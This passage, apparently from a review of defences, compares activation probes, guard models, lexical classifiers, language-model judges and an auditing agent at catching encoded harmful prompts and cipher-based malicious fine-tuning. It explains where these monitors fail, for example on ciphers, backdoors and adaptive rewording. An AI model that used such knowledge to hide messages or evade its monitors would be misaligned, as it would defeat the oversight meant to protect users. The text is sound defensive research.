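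For the ciphers, He and colleagues report only AUROC, so a threshold set on plain text could still miss many encoded messages if encoding shifted all the scores. The AUROC of 0.999 on plain text also suggests that the test was easy. In one of their two biology tests, the harmless examples were ordinary chats on any subject, so a probe could score well by recognizing biology. The other test contains only conversations about biology, some of them harmful. On a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the main probe scored 0.96 on the first test and 0.68 on the second.

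The researchers also wrote 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and translation requests, based on 64 alarming biological terms. All the probes and a fine-tuned language-model classifier did worse on these, so reading a message correctly is not enough to judge it correctly.

A probe on the model that will answer the request has an advantage over a separate guard because it reads that model's own internal activations. The model must decode a message to carry out the request in it, and as it gets better at decoding, its activations should contain more information for the probe to use. This should shrink the gap between recipient and auditor that Anwar and colleagues measured. They did not test the probe against people who know about it and write prompts to keep its score low, which they list as a limitation.

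### Telling unread messages from ignored ones

When a guard model lets an encoded attack through, its developer needs to know whether the model failed to decode the message or decoded it and still classified it as safe. The first failure calls for a decoder or a more capable model, and the second for better classification training. Zhang and colleagues designed *Unread or Unenforced?* to distinguish between these failures in Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

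Each guard received 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts on matching topics, in plain text and in 19 encodings. Each run yielded the guard's verdict and the score of a probe trained only on plain-text prompts. A harmful prompt counts as "decoded but not blocked" if the probe flags it but the guard allows it.

These probes seemed to detect harmful text in most of the encodings until the researchers controlled for length. The harmful prompts averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, so ranking them by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654. Every encoding preserves the difference, because a longer message has a longer encoded form.

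An ordinary permutation test doesn't detect when a probe relies only on prompt length. The test shuffles the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the prompts many times and checks whether the probe does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling also breaks the link between label and length, so a probe that uses only length will pass the test and appear to use the message's content.

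Zhang and colleagues' control shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length. Suppose a test has four long texts, three of them harmful, and four short texts, one of them harmful. A probe that scores texts only by whether they are long or short has an AUROC of 0.75. Shuffling the labels among all eight texts gives an average AUROC of 0.5, so the probe appears to succeed. Shuffling them only within each length group always leaves three harmful texts in the long group and one in the short group, so the AUROC stays at 0.75 and the probe does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

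The researchers used ten length groups and 200 shuffles. They tried the probe at 32 layers and two positions in the text, and kept the best of the 64 results. To allow for this choice, they also took the best of 64 in each shuffle.

Three further checks followed. The first required the probe to score clearly higher than it did on encodings that the guard's base model (the general model it was made from) could never restate. The second tested the probe only on prompts whose plain versions it had not seen in training, since it might otherwise recognize individual prompts. The third required the guard to block more encoded harmful prompts than harmless plain prompts in the same wrapper.

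| Encodings that still pass after each check | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Shuffling within length groups | 6 | 7 |
| Comparison with encodings the base model can't restate | 4 | 4 |
| New prompts only | 3 | 4 |
| Plain text in the same wrapper | 3 | 3 |

Some early results looked stronger than they were. On one alphabet shift, a probe suggested that Llama Guard could read 77 of 100 harmful prompts, although it blocked none. The probe had almost certainly picked up a surface feature, because Llama Guard's base model couldn't restate a single text in that encoding. The highest AUROC among the genuine results fell from 0.985 to 0.845 when the researchers tested only new prompts.

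Three encodings remained for each guard: look-alike letters, invisible characters between letters, and reversed word order, which leaves the words intact and served as a control. With invisible characters, Llama Guard blocked 83 of 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked 71. The researchers estimate that Llama Guard decoded another 8 without blocking them, and WildGuard another 7. With look-alike letters, the estimates were smaller and their ranges included zero.

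This is weak evidence that the third condition fails. The probe counts a prompt as decoded if it scores higher than three-quarters of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so it also counts a quarter of the harmless prompts as decoded. If the harmful prompts that a guard failed to read scored like harmless ones, about 4 of Llama Guard's 17 misses and 7 of WildGuard's 29 would count as decoded by chance. The probe counted 8 of Llama Guard's misses as decoded, which is more than expected by chance, and 7 of WildGuard's, which is about the number expected.

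Zhang and colleagues also point out that a probe can find a message in a guard's internal activity even if the guard does not use it to reach its verdict. Testing whether the guard uses the message would require an intervention, such as removing the information from that activity and checking whether the verdict changes.

The study doesn't establish why the guards failed on true ciphers. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any of 12 ciphers and number formats, but the probe did no better than its controls on these encodings. The researchers record these cases as "unmeasured" rather than "not decoded" because the probe, a weighted sum at one layer, could miss a message that the guard represents in a more complicated way. Results from He and colleagues make it more likely that the guards couldn't read the ciphers, since Llama Guard 3 is derived from Llama-3.1-8B, and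 that model's internal activity revealed little until it had learned the ciphers.

### Hidden states against word and character n-grams

If a language model's internal activity carries more information than the text does, a detector that uses that activity should beat an n-gram classifier on unfamiliar attacks. *MechAudit-40*, by Guo and colleagues, compares the two on 40 attack methods against five open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. There are five methods in each of eight categories, including jailbreaks, injected instructions, poisoned databases and backdoors, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model and activated by a trigger.

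Their auditor reads the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, across all layers. It has two parts. One is a set of decision trees trained on known attacks. The other measures how far the activations lie from their usual range on harmless prompts, so it can catch attacks unlike the known ones. The auditor flags a run if either part's score exceeds its threshold.

The text control is a linear classifier on word 1–2-grams and character 3–5-grams, the features a typical lexical auditor uses. All detectors had a nominal false-positive limit of 1%, and Guo and colleagues removed each method from training before testing on it.

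| Detector | AUROC | Average recall | False-positive rate | Recall on its worst attack | Attacks with recall of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechAudit auditor | 0.993 | 81.1% | 0.70% | 50.4% | 40 of 40 |
| Word and character n-grams | 0.989 | 92.7% | 0.71% | 0.0% | 37 of 40 |
| Linear classifier on all layers | 0.992 | 90.7% | 0.47% | 0.5% | 38 of 40 |
| Single-layer probe | 0.961 | 32.1% | 0.41% | 4.3% | 0 of 40 |
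| Several combined probes | 0.956 | 28.1% | 0.23% | 4.5% | 0 of 40 |

The n-gram classifier had the highest average recall, well above the hidden-state auditor's, but it missed one attack completely. Guo and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more than the average, because an attacker who can choose the method would choose the one the classifier misses. They don't name that attack. A backdoor is a plausible candidate, because an n-gram classifier has little to count when the trigger is absent from its training texts, and the three attacks that the hidden-state auditor caught least often were all backdoors.

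One category contains five methods that change the form of a request, for example by enciphering it, reversing its order, drawing its text with symbols or writing it as program code. The hidden-state auditor's recall on these methods ranged from 85.4% to 89.6%, with a mean of 87.2%.

The study doesn't report the text control's recall on the encoding category. In tests that held out whole categories, the text control averaged 91.5% recall across the eight categories, with 41.4% on its worst. If the average weights all categories equally, the other seven must total 690.6 out of a possible 700, so each must be at least 90.6%. Recall on the encoding category would then be either 41.4% or more than 90%.

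Both figures are far above what n-grams should achieve on the content of a fully encoded message, probably because the detectors had an easier task. Guo and colleagues paired each attacked run with a clean run of the same underlying task, and an alert means that an attack is present, not that the message is harmful. A classifier can recognize many attacks from the unencoded instructions around the encoded part. Some of the harmless examples also contained encoded text, which makes detecting encoding alone less useful, but the surrounding instructions could still differ.

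The hidden-state auditor may also detect an attack when the model has not decoded the message. Hidden states predicted whether an attack would succeed no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.51.

All the attacks were non-adaptive: nobody designed them to evade these detectors. An attacker who knew about the text control could reword the wrapper, and one who knew about the hidden-state auditor could search for prompts that it scores as normal. The auditor also needs calibration for each model. With both the model and the attack category held out, its AUROC was 0.915, but its recall at the old threshold was 5.0%.

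### Current language models as judges

A language model can also judge a text directly by answering questions about it. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six systems the 100 harmful requests that Zhang and colleagues used. Five were general language models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three versions of GLM. The sixth was Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns only probabilities for answers to preset questions.

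Six judges received the same requests, first in English and then in Chinese. Each judge passed between 8% and 14% of the Chinese versions of requests it had flagged in English, a range too narrow to rank the judges. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, because the five general models changed between 4.8% and 8.6% of their verdicts when they received the same requests again unaltered.

In the first attempt at this test, the language model that translated the requests silently refused 43% of them, and the general judges seemed to let through 23% to 38%, against 8% for Jev. The difference disappeared once the researchers had translations of all 100 requests. Anyone who uses a language model to prepare encoded or translated test data should therefore check each item before attributing errors to the classifier.

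Li and colleagues also tried four character-level encodings, and Jev let through 0% to 10% of the requests it had flagged in plain text. In Base64, it still flagged at least 71 of the 100 requests, while Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard blocked none in Zhang and colleagues' test. The two studies used different wrappers, but the difference is large and fits the evidence that small models often can't decode Base64 and larger ones can.

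But the researchers encoded only harmful requests, so a judge that flagged everything in Base64 would have done even better. Their wrapper also included an instruction to decode the string and follow it, which is suspicious by itself. Jev's verdict usually stayed the same after encoding, but the results don't show whether that was because of the encoded message.

Being a neural network is in any case no guarantee, as the low recall of PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard on obfuscated injections showed.

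### An agent that worked out a cipher from examples

A classifier that scores a text once has to recognize an encoding immediately. An agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps, can gather examples, guess the rule and test the guess. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built such an agent for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A customer could fine-tune a model to use a private cipher and then exchange harmful messages with it in that cipher. A filter would not flag the training data, because everything harmful in it would be encoded.

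The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training examples, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a test of 330 harmful prompts, and write programs to encode or decode text. It ends each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

In one audit, the agent worked out the cipher from three training examples. It encoded a harmful question and sent it to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model replied that the message seemed scrambled. The fine-tuned model answered in the cipher, and the agent decoded the answer, found it harmful and concluded that the fine-tuning was malicious. All three conditions are visible in this record because the agent wrote out the decoded message and based its verdict on it.

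Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious and five harmless fine-tuned models. With all its tools, the auditing agent detected 56.2% of the malicious cases at a 1% false-positive rate. This figure is an average over very different attacks, only two of which hid messages by encoding them, so it doesn't measure how often the agent detects ciphers.

The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is also imprecise. The researchers audited each of five harmless models 20 times, so a 1% rate means one false alarm in 100 audits, and a single unusual score can move the threshold a long way. The agent that could not run programs detected 4.2% at this false-positive rate, but when the researchers allowed five false alarms, the two versions of the agent had almost equal detection rates, at 59.5% and 60.1%.

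The agent could study a whole dataset in the cipher, whereas a prompt filter often receives one short message. Safety filters can also block the auditor. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 partly because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 made it refuse explicit cipher content.

### Cost and delay

Li and colleagues measured how long each judge took and how often it flagged plain-text requests. The harmless requests were deliberately similar in subject to the harmful ones, so false alarms should be rarer on everyday traffic.

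| Judge | Median time | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.7 s | 79% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9 s | 81% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.6 s | 79% | 15% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8.7 s | 81% | 9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.1 s | 88% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.9 s | 89% | 12% |

Even the fastest judge took more than a hundred times as long as Majhi and colleagues' lexical classifiers, though only the judge's time includes network delay.

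A probe takes much less compute than a judge if the developer already runs the model it reads. The model computes its internal activity anyway, and the probe adds only a weighted sum per token. The main probe built by He and colleagues has 262,000 parameters, compared with about 90 million for the add-on that turned the same model into a classifier. On the stricter AUROC, the probe and the classifier both scored 0.82 for biology. The probe scored higher for chemistry (0.76 against 0.66) and lower on a broader set of high-stakes conversations (0.67 against 0.74).

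The saving depends on access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. Unlike a lexical auditor, a probe can't stop a prompt before the model starts processing it. A developer who switches to a different model also has to train a new probe.

Zhang and colleagues cite an impossibility result from Fairoze and colleagues (2026), under which no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate all adversarial prompts from harmless ones. The result concerns the worst case and doesn't rule out decoders that need little compute for known encodings.

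A developer can reduce processing time by sending only some prompts to the slower classifier. A separate encoding detector is better for selecting them than the lexical auditor's own score, which hardly varies among encoded texts. The coding assistant in the earlier example receives 10,000 prompts a day, of which 205 contain encoded text. A detector that caught all of these and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the rest would pass on about 283 prompts. At 8.7 seconds each, GLM-5.2 would take about 41 minutes to classify them, compared with about 24 hours for all 10,000.

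If the judge had the same 9% false-positive rate on encoded text as on plain text, it would wrongly stop about 18 of the 200 harmless encoded prompts, whereas a blanket block would stop them all. Nobody has measured these judges' false-positive rate on encoded text, so the developer would have to test it on harmless encoded prompts first.
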